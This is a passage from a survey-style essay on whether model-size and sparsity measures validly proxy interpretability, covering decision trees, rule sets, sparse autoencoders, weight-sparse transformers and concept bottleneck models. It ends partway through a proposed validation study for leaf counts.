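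The wording of an explanation can matter too. Earlier systems in this line of research used hand-written templates to turn learned rules into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people learning a strategy on their own with people given either explanations generated by language models or concise ones written by experts. It concluded that the language models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

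### Why more complete explanations can be easier to learn from

An explanation can be short because it leaves things out, and readers have to guess the rest. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* with a program that recommended music. The program found artists by looking at what similar listeners played, then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees that used features such as loudness and tempo.

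Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of the system the explanations described (completeness) and how accurately they described the part they covered (soundness). The most complete version included a flowchart of the whole process, which the least complete left out. The soundest version showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced them all with a tree containing a single question. Four groups received different combinations of completeness and soundness. The researchers scored each person's mental model, their picture of how the system worked, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

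People with the most complete and soundest explanations had three of the top four scores, while those with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst. On average, the two groups with the most complete explanations identified more of the features the program used (5.5 against 4.3) and named fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3).

Completeness probably helped because the reasons for choosing a song do not explain how the program chose the artist. The flowchart showed that step, and half of the people who consulted it described the process correctly. People also tended to fill gaps with guesses. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. But the scoring may have exaggerated the benefit, since a fuller explanation gives people more correct things to mention.

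The extra detail took effort to read, but people with the most complete explanations were more likely to think it was worthwhile. Kulesza and colleagues compared ratings of benefit with ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The balance was most favourable among people who had complete explanations with the one-question tree, although that group also included the three people who trusted their explanations least. The actual trees were more demanding. People who saw them expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often, and looked at the flowchart less.

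The study had only 17 participants, four or five in each group, and did not test for statistical significance. Even if the explanations had made no difference, there would have been about a 12% chance that one of the four groups would get at least three of the top four scores.

More recent work suggests that the effort depends partly on how the detail is presented. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) found that detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries. When people could reveal the detail step by step, they took in more of it and reported about the same mental load as people who had summaries.

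### Charging for unfamiliar concepts

A shorter model is easier to understand when it is short because it uses concepts that readers already have. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that holds if an even number of five facts are true. Written out in full, it takes 16 rules with 80 conditions, but only 8 rules with 16 conditions if three invented concepts each check a smaller group of the facts. They argue that the shorter version is much easier to comprehend, but they know of no psychological work that supports this and leave open whether compression is the decisive factor. A reader who knows what an even number is can replace either version with one sentence, while other readers would have to work through four layers of definitions in the shorter version to classify a case.

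Defenders of complexity measures can reply that the counts need improving, not abandoning. If new concepts are hard, a measure can charge for them:

cost = conditions + u₁(1 − k₁) + u₂(1 − k₂) + …

For each concept, k is the chance that a reader already knows it, and u is the amount it adds to a definition's score if she does not. Lage and colleagues found that each new concept added about 6 seconds and each new line about 1, so suppose for illustration that an unfamiliar concept counts as much as 6 conditions. For readers who have never met the idea of a parent, the short definition of grandparent then scores 10 and the long one 8, so the long one is simpler. The short one becomes simpler if more than a third of readers know the concept. For great-grandparent, the short definition is simpler even for readers who don't know the concept, with a score of 11 against 24.

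This is a reasonable reply, but k and u depend on the readers, so researchers could no longer compute the measure from the model alone. They would need to know which concepts the intended readers recognise, how long the others take to learn, and how quickly the charge falls with practice. Schmid and colleagues offer one way to collect some of this information, by recording how often people correctly name a concept from its definition alone.

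Fürnkranz and colleagues used a concept's prominence on Wikipedia as a proxy for its familiarity. They measured prominence with PageRank, a score based on how pages link to one another, and compared it with how plausible people found rules containing the concept. For rules about cities and traffic accidents, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.07, and none was statistically significant. Prominence on Wikipedia may be a poor guide to what people recognise, or recognition may have little effect on plausibility. The experiment did not measure recognition directly, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

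Asking people about concepts could still take less time than testing every model. If 20 loan officers spent half a minute on each of 50 terms, the bank would need a little over eight hours of their time in total, and it could reuse the answers for every tree built from those terms. It would then have to check whether term weights based on these answers predicted how well officers used whole trees.

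The questions would also have to test whether officers knew how the model defined a term, as well as whether they recognised the word. An officer may think "missed payment" means one that is 30 days late, while the bank's tree counts a payment that is one day late. She would say she knew the term, so the measure would add nothing for it, but she would misapply the tree to every applicant who had once paid a week late.

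## Sparsity as a proxy in research on neural networks

A unit in a large neural network has no definition to look up, unlike "missed payment" in a bank's decision tree, because nobody chose what the unit would respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Reading every weight is also impractical, since a billion weights would take about 32 years at one second each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, therefore look for parts that are few enough to inspect and that each mean something on their own.

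Single units are usually poor candidates for interpretation, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) calls this polysemanticity and gives the usual explanation, superposition. A network seems to represent more features than it has units, so it stores each feature as a pattern across many units, called a direction, and these patterns overlap.

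### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the first network's activations (the outputs of its units) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. A researcher runs text through a language model and records the activations at one layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. These form a list of numbers x. An encoder turns x into a longer list h, with one entry for every feature in the dictionary:

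h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the active features:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each column of W_D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the active features, and λ sets the weight of that sum. L0 is the number of active features for a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Because training adjusts the model gradually, it needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so it penalises total strength instead of L0, which changes in jumps.

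Suppose the activations are two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first way and 0.2 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Training would also reduce that feature's strength from 2 to 1.95, because this lowers the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 in error. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active features directly. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep the K strongest features and set the rest to zero.

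L0, the number of features active on a token, is comparable to the number of questions on a path through a decision tree, and the size of the dictionary is comparable to the number of leaves. In an autoencoder with 65,000 features and an L0 of 50, a person has to look up 50 features to understand one token and all 65,000 to audit the dictionary.

### Where simplicity enters as an assumption

The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers assume that the network represents each input with a few meaningful features out of many, so that a sparse rewriting will recover them. This may often be true, but training can also lower the loss without helping a reader understand the network. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with an L0 of 1. It could rebuild every activation perfectly but explain nothing, because it could have a separate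 entry for each one, much like a loan program that writes one rule for every past applicant.

A more realistic failure is feature absorption. Suppose one in ten mentions of a mammal is a mention of a pig. If the autoencoder has separate features for "pig" and "mammal", a pig activates both and any other mammal activates one, for an average of 1.1 active features per mention. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", the average falls to 1. This lowers the penalty, but anyone who reads the second feature as "mammal" will be wrong about pigs. The gaps are often less regular. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

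An L0 that is too low therefore encourages an autoencoder to merge or split concepts. Yao and colleagues add that a fixed L0 cannot suit every text, since some passages involve more ideas than others. Their autoencoder estimates how complex a passage is and sets the number of active features accordingly. In one comparison, it used between 103 and 394 features, while a standard autoencoder always used 80. They report that it did better than autoencoders with a fixed L0 on reconstruction and interpretability metrics.

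### Better scores on the proxy

Most researchers have judged a new kind of autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether improvements on that measure also make autoencoders better for other purposes. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They scored each autoencoder on eight metrics. One measures whether a single feature matches a known concept. Another measures whether editing features can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

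The improvements did not reliably carry over. A design called Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, rebuilt activations less accurately than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of L0. No single L0 was best, either.

| Purpose | L0 that tended to do best |
|---|---|
| Features that are easy to describe | Low |
| Accurate reconstruction | High |
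| Avoiding absorption | High |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | High, often above 400 |
| Matching single concepts | Sometimes moderate |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The first row gives some support for sparsity as a proxy for explainability, but the other rows show that sparsity can have drawbacks. A researcher who reduced L0 to make features easier to describe would also increase absorption, which could make the descriptions less reliable.

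Some of the eight metrics are poor measures. Chanin (2026), who helped create the benchmark, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and two failed. One gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they trained. The other, at some settings, gave worse scores to autoencoders that had recovered more of the true features in artificial data. Matryoshka's lead on those two metrics is therefore weak evidence, but it also led on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and on metrics that did better in the audit.

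Chanin also found that the metrics agreed moderately on autoencoders of very different designs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all on similar ones (0.08). Like leaf counts, the metrics are least reliable for comparing similar models, which is what researchers usually do.

### Language models as judges

The first row of the table depends on an automated score. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about baking". A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. This procedure resembles the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, with a language model in place of the person.

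Researchers use the score because an autoencoder may have far more features than people could label. But the score is also a proxy, since a language model might understand a description that would confuse a person, or do badly with one that an expert would find obvious. Karvonen and colleagues concede that such metrics may not reflect what researchers learn by examining features directly.

Chanin's audit shows that the automated score is repeatable. One widely used autoencoder scored about 0.84 in five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But this doesn't show that the score measures what people understand, and none of the audit's tests involved people. Chanin couldn't check the score against artificial data either, because artificial features have no meaning to describe in words. When Chanin compared variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished them,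 and the automated score was not one of the seven.

A high score may also reflect the text more than the network. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a randomly initialised one has not been trained, so it has learned nothing about baking. If an autoencoder still finds a feature that responds to words about baking, the pattern must come from the text. A reader would learn very little about what the network computes from a correct description of that feature. A researcher can control for this by also scoring an untrained copy of the network.

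### Interpretable features and useful ones

Researchers also use features to steer a language model, that is, to change what it writes. Strengthening a feature for cake, for example, should make the model write about cake. If v is the feature's direction, m its usual maximum strength and α a chosen multiplier, the new activations are

x + αmv

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of L0. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so fluent text that never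 mentioned the concept would score zero.

Kendall's tau between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. In about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders.

| Approximate L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
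| Kendall's tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each value comes from just 15 autoencoders, and only the first is statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities, which are the best ones for steering, the overall correlation disappeared.

The true correlation could be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because random error in either score would weaken it, and the final steering scores relied on five instructions per concept. Even so, a researcher who chose an autoencoder for steering by its interpretability score would often choose the wrong one. The study measures usefulness for controlling a model and doesn't test whether people make better decisions with interpretable features, since language models judged both interpretability and steering.

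### Very few active features

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, pushed sparsity further and concluded that interpretability collapses. They attached sparse autoencoders with a dictionary of 8,192 features to a network that encodes simple computer-generated images, and cut the number of active features from 500 to 50 during training. They counted a feature as dead if it was active for fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs, and as specialised if it carried a lot of information about one property of the image, such as shape or wall colour.

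| Images | Dead at 500 active | Dead at 50 active | Dead with a strength penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (black and white, five properties) | 1.2% | 34.4% | 41.7% |
| Shapes3D (colour, six properties) | 4.8% | 62.7% | 90.6% |

Another 100 rounds of training revived almost none of the dead features. A standard measure of how well the network separated the properties stayed roughly stable, so a researcher looking only at that measure would have missed the change.

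Dead features are wasteful, but they don't make a model harder to understand, because a feature that is never active gives a reader nothing to interpret. Some of the increase also follows from the definition. If 500 features were active per input, spread evenly over the dictionary, each feature would be active for about 6% of inputs. With 50, that falls to 0.6%, much closer to the cut-off of 0.1%.

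On Shapes3D, the number of specialised features fell from 905 to 328, but the number of live features fell in proportion. About 12% of live features were specialised before the cut and 11% after it, and the share was also about 11% with the strength penalty. The same check isn't possible for dSprites because the paper gives two different counts of specialised features at 50 active, 1,188 and 328. The results show that extreme sparsity leaves fewer features, which may no longer cover everything a reader wants to know about. Whether the remaining features are less interpretable is still unknown, since no person tried to interpret any of them.

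### Networks with few connections

Even if every feature were perfectly clear, the connections between features would still need explaining. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes "interference weights", which appear to link two features but do nothing useful. They arise because all the features have to share a limited number of units.

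Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by making the connections themselves sparse. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value.

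These circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and they read three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model copies that sign to the end of the text.

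The circuit for closing brackets provides better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes. The model must close a list with two brackets if the list is nested inside another. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and outputs two brackets if the average is high. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to omit the second bracket. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

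That prediction is a demanding test of simulatability, and nobody could have made it from a count of connections alone. But the researchers who passed the test had built the models themselves and had picked the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. The paper's main text reports no experiment in which other people tried to understand a sparse circuit, or in which anyone spent a day on a dense one for comparison. The sixteenfold reduction is in circuit size, and nobody has measured how much it helps people understand the circuits.

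The small circuits also have many connections to the rest of the network. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt they could have traced this circuit without examples of the task. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect the method to produce competitive systems.

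A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program later replicated the main findings but argued, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, that the circuits may not match what the full models compute. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect check. If the criticism is right, a reader could understand a circuit completely and still have a false belief about the model.

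In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters. To pass, the rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect and apply to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test also required the rule to hold on ten new samples.

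| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues (code) | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 0.4% |

The two story models make the best comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. If the sampled weights are typical, then per 100 possible weights, the sparse model has about 0.2 with a clear explanation and 1.8 without one, while the dense model has 1.5 with and 98.5 without. Sparsity helped mostly by removing weights that had no clear explanation. Most of the remaining weights still had none, and a language model wrote all the rules.

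The benefit may also depend on how a network becomes sparse. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) studied image models that had weights removed after training instead of during it, and concluded that this sparsity did not make them simpler.

### Fifty people and eight models

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) study concept bottleneck models, which score an image for named concepts such as "red bill" and then use only those scores to make a decision, such as which species of bird the image shows. Many researchers make these models sparse so that each decision depends on a few concepts. Panousis and Marcos cite some support for this practice from a 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which users preferred explanations with only a handful of concepts.

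Panousis and Marcos argue that a short list of concepts is useless if the concepts are wrong. Their measure, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of sparsity (the share of concepts that are inactive), precision (the share of active concepts that are present in the image), and accuracy (the share of images that the model classifies correctly).

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Two of their bird models show why precision matters. Both choose from 312 concepts.

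| | Active concepts per image | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | about 8 | 17.5% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| Model B | about 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% | 0.72 |

Model A is slightly sparser, but more than four fifths of the concepts it lists do not appear in the image. Sparsity tended to help within a single method, though, because concepts that passed a stricter threshold were more often correct.

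In the experiment, 50 participants each saw 30 images with the model's active concepts. For each image, they rated how confident they were that the model had classified it correctly, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). Panousis and Marcos averaged these ratings for each model and called the result trust.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
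| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

Judging by the published p-values, each correlation is based on only eight averages, presumably one per model. The 95% confidence interval for sparsity's correlation with trust then runs from about −0.13 to 0.93, so sparsity might predict trust well or not at all. The data also can't separate Clarity from precision. Leaving sparsity out of the formula made practically no difference to the correlation with trust, which suggests participants responded mainly to whether the concepts were right.

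Trust in this sense is a form of plausibility, because it measures how confident participants were that the model was right, whether or not it was. If anything, they were more confident in the less accurate models, although with eight averages that could easily be chance. It would have been more useful to measure, from the same answers, how often participants who saw the concepts could tell a correct classification from a mistake.

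## Why the proxies remain unvalidated and what validation requires

Panousis and Marcos at least showed their models to people, which is unusual. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of them used terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of study with people.

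The denominator comes from a keyword search, so it probably includes surveys, theoretical papers and applications that never proposed a way of explaining anything. The search can also miss a paper that tested people but described the test in unusual words. But for the true share of papers that tested people to be 5%, Suh and colleagues would have had to miss about 785 of them, six times as many as they found.

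An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues (2023), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, covered a narrower set of about 300 papers, each of which introduced an explanation method at a major conference between 2014 and 2020. About one in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few chosen examples. Because the two reviews covered such different sets of papers, they don't show that testing fell from 20% to under 1%. Neither figure shows how many of the tests were about simplicity.

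### How recent papers justify counting

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They measure the interpretability of linear models by the number of non-zero coefficients, and of trees by the number of nodes. They argue that human evaluations are subjective and nearly impossible to standardise across types of model, so they compare these counts only between models of the same type. This sensibly avoids deciding how many nodes equal one coefficient.

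They describe the counts as "consistent, quantifiable bounds on the cognitive effort required to understand the models", but cite no source for this claim. Elsewhere they cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, Lipton, and a 2020 review by Arrieta and colleagues to support the point that interpretability is partly subjective. None of the three is an experiment on people.

Billa and colleagues write in their conclusion that they "did not attempt to quantify interpretability itself". Yet they report that a program that searches for the smallest accurate tree produces "more compact and therefore more easily interpretable models" than an ordinary program. The program took about a hundred times as long to train and was slightly less accurate. They call the extra time an "interpretability tax", but they have shown only that it produces a smaller tree.

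Billa and colleagues' discussion suggests that the counts miss something even within a model family. A polynomial regression can include a term such as income squared times loan size, which counts as one coefficient, just as plain income does. They consider such models less transparent for reasons beyond the number of terms. They also criticise a 2025 study whose criteria ranked decision trees low for interpretability, calling the result counter-intuitive. Without data from people, they can check a measure only against intuition, so a measure that correctly contradicted the common belief that trees are interpretable would look wrong.

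Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) measure rule sets by their total number of conditions in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, which has since been revised to cite work from 2026. They write that this number reflects the effort an expert needs to understand the model and is "therefore a natural proxy for interpretability". They cite no source for this either. For the length of individual rules, they cite a book by Nelson Cowan on working memory. Their rules average between 1 and 5 conditions, depending on the dataset, which roughly fits Cowan's limit of about four items. But little about whole models follows from that limit, and their largest averaged 156 rules with 687 conditions.

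The count also doesn't measure the improvement that the paper is about. A rule list might start with a rule about flights in winter snow, followed by one about evening flights from large airports. The second rule then covers only flights that are not in winter snow, although snow doesn't appear in its text. Yang and van Leeuwen designed their rules so that each can be read on its own, whatever other rules the model contains. But on a diabetes dataset, a rule list averaged 5 conditions and their model 6, so by their count the list is more interpretable.

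Some of the papers Yang and van Leeuwen cite contain relevant evidence. They cite Lakkaraju and colleagues for a method of learning rule sets, but Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran a user study. According to Lage and colleagues, people in that study described a model's decisions faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists. This supports leaving rules unordered, but not counting conditions to measure explainability. Yang and van Leeuwen also cite Fürnkranz and colleagues, who tested the effect of rule length on people, but they do so to acknowledge that understanding depends on more than complexity.

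In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed some version of explanation size as a metric, compared with a median of 5 across all 41 groups of metrics. This count doesn't show how many of those publications tested the metric. The review files size under parsimony, which it defines as keeping explanations concise "to support interpretability", so the link to interpretability is part of the definition. It also classes size among the metrics that don't depend on the model, so a short explanation that is wrong about the model scores as well as an equally short one that is right.

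In 2020, Margot and Luta conceded that adding up the lengths of all the rules "seems naive", but considered it reasonable because shorter rule sets "should be" easier to understand. They then claimed that a high simplicity score ensures that people can easily understand the model. The score can't ensure this, because it is relative. The smallest model in a comparison gets the maximum score of 1, even if it has 5,000 conditions and the others have more. To judge a model on its own, they suggested surveying people about the largest rule set they would accept. This would involve people in the evaluation, but someone may be willing to use a rule set and still misapply it.

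### Four questions for a measure

A measure is validated for particular users, tasks and models if differences in its value predict differences in what those people can do. Validation requires testing whether the measure predicts people's performance with new models, with models outside the range of sizes already tested, for other users and tasks, and after programs have optimised models to score well on it.

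A correlation among the models in an experiment doesn't answer the question about new models. Researchers have to use that experiment to write down a prediction, then test people on models that played no part in it. A simple score for the prediction is

skill = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is people's error rate on a new model, ŷ is the rate predicted from the model's size, and ȳ is the average rate in the original experiment. Suppose size predicts error rates of 4%, 5% and 9% for three new trees, people's actual rates are 3%, 6% and 12%, and the original average was 5%. The squared errors add up to 11 for the prediction and 54 for the average, so the skill is 1 − 11/54, or about 0.8. A skill of zero would mean that knowing the sizes helped no more than guessing the average every time. Ranking models is easier, since the measure then has to get only their order right. A rule such as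 "no more than 10 leaves" requires it to predict the error rates themselves.

Current papers often use models larger than any that experimenters have tested. Billa and colleagues limit trees to 6 questions per path because they consider deeper ones hard to interpret, but a tree of that depth can have 64 leaves. Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 leaves. Lage and colleagues tested rule sets of up to 10 lines, while Yang and van Leeuwen's largest model has about 150 rules.

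Some of the evidence cited for using model size as a proxy comes from a different task. Lage and colleagues support the proxy partly with a 2000 study by the psychologist Jacob Feldman, who found that people are less successful at learning a category when its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula for it, is higher. The study is among the best evidence that a formal measure of complexity can predict human performance. But Feldman's participants learned categories from examples, whereas a loan officer applies rules that someone has already written. Feldman's measure also uses the shortest possible formula, and a printed rule set may be much longer.

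### What happens when a program minimises the count

Optimisation is the hardest of the four tests, because it changes which models people see. Suppose a loan officer has a 2% chance of misapplying a condition about a familiar fact, such as a missed payment, and a 10% chance of misapplying an obscure one, such as whether "revolving utilisation" (the share of their credit-card limits that applicants are using) exceeds 0.43. She would then misapply a rule with three familiar conditions about 6% of the time, and a rule with one obscure condition 10% of the time.

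Suppose the bank has 100 equally accurate rules. Ninety-five use only familiar facts and have 3 to 12 conditions each. The other five use one or two obscure conditions. Among the 95, officers always make fewer mistakes with rules that have fewer conditions. Researchers who test 20 rules at random will include one obscure rule on average, with about a 32% chance of including none. They would probably report that length predicts mistakes well. But a program that picks the shortest rule will choose one with a single obscure condition, and officers will make more mistakes with it than with the best familiar rule.

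This is an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Nothing in the program makes it favor familiar facts.

Yang and van Leeuwen's program has no such reason either, because it chooses rules by description length and its code uses the same number of bits to specify any feature. If a bank has 30 facts about each applicant, specifying one takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, whether it is income or revolving utilisation. The code could be changed. A feature with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the bank could assign a familiar fact a probability of 1/4, which takes 2 bits, and an obscure one a probability of 1/256, which takes 8. The program would then use the obscure fact only if it shortened the rest of the description by enough to offset the extra bits.

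Researchers would have to repeat the test after such a change, because a program that can no longer use obscure facts to reduce the number of conditions may do so by other means, perhaps by combining familiar facts in ways that make little sense to an officer.

### Why so few researchers do this

The obvious obstacle to validation is cost. Billa and colleagues' benchmark involved more than 14,000 model evaluations, and nobody could afford to run each one with human participants. This expense is a good reason to want a proxy, but also to validate it, since many researchers could share the cost of a single good study.

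Small samples are a less obvious problem, because the number of models matters as well as the number of people. If an experiment on 10 trees finds a correlation of 0.6 between tree size and mistakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 40 trees, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.77. Recruiting more people makes the error rate for each tree more precise, but finding out what would happen with other trees requires building them and preparing questions about them.

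Lage and colleagues observe that papers proposing new methods either omit human evaluation or compare the new method with existing ones, without trying to reach general conclusions. Such a comparison can usefully show that people do better with the new method's models. But the models usually differ in several ways, so it can't show which difference helped.

Researchers also disagree about what the proxies should predict. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of a system that advises doctors. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance, while short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust. Longer explanations would therefore seem better to a researcher who wanted doctors to trust the system, but worse to one who wanted them to check its advice.

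Such differences may account for some of the conflicting results in the field. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people simulate longer models less accurately, but in other studies larger models seemed more interpretable. Lage and colleagues point out this conflict and say it is unclear whether it comes from the models, the tasks, the subjects or the meaning of "interpretability". Differences in meaning probably contribute, and the results could all be right, because the studies measured different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured errors in predicting a model's output, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students which models they found understandable, and Kulesza and colleagues scored people's descriptions of a music recommender.

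Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people are poor judges of explanations, and that their ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and their cultural background. This is a fair objection to asking a few people whether they like an explanation, but it applies less to counting their mistakes. If results vary between groups of users, a size metric that doesn't account for those differences can't be right for all of them.

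### Measures learned from people

Some researchers have tried to learn from people what makes a model easy to understand, instead of assuming that size does. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, a separate 2018 paper by Lage and colleagues, does this most directly. Their method starts with a varied collection of models that all predict well. The researchers time how long people take to work out one model's predictions, then use the result to estimate how people would do with similar models. The method then picks the most promising model to test next. Only a few models need testing, so a program can feasibly search for one that people find easy to understand, and nobody has to define "easy" with a formula.

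The results suggested that different proxies suited different datasets, so a count that works for one bank's data might not work for another's. The search also produces a model rather than a measure, so the next project has to recruit people again.

Virgolin and colleagues (2020) did produce a reusable measure, in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They surveyed people about mathematical formulas, testing simulatability and whether people could work out properties of a formula. They then fitted a score to the answers:

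score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the number of symbols, o is the number of operations, f is the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic (such as a sine or logarithm), and c is the number of times such operations occur directly inside one another. A higher score means a more interpretable formula.

Appending "+ x" to a formula adds two symbols and one operation, so it lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of a term adds only one symbol but lowers the score by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine goes directly inside a logarithm. A plain count of symbols would penalize the addition more, but the survey suggests that the sine makes a formula harder for these readers to interpret.

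When Virgolin and colleagues had a program maximise this score instead of minimising size, it found formulas that were at least as accurate for a given trade-off and, in the researchers' own judgement, arguably more interpretable. The survey participants had seen formulas from before the optimisation, so we can't tell from the survey whether the program found ways to raise the score without helping readers.

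A 2021 paper by Virgolin and colleagues, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, comes closer to testing this. During the search, the program repeatedly showed a user two of its current candidate formulas and asked which was less complex. A small neural network learned from the answers and guided the rest of the search. In experiments with 61 participants, the network learned very different measures for different users, and users tended to prefer the resulting formulas to ones found with a general measure. But the program learned what looked complex to each person, and Piltaver and colleagues' results for trees show that perceived difficulty can vary a great deal while accuracy hardly changes.

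Language models might make such studies cheaper by standing in for users. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated an earlier user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how well they agreed with people depended on the model and its setup.

Comparing the simulated answers with those of real participants was the right check, but it covered a choice between two kinds of explanation, not the effect of size. Simulated users may be especially unsuitable for studying size, because a language model doesn't get bored reading a long rule set or lose its place in a diagram, and it may know technical terms that a loan officer would have to look up. It could therefore find the large model easy and the obscure condition even easier. Researchers would have to ask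 any simulated user the same four questions.

### A study that could validate leaf counts

The bank's researchers want to claim that a tree with fewer leaves is easier for loan officers to apply. They could test leaf count as a measure of ease with 96 trees in four batches of 24, using data from several lenders. Each tree's questions would come from facts that the lender records, including obscure ones.

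| Trees | Who uses them | What the results are for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 leaves, from an ordinary program | Loan officers | Fitting the prediction |
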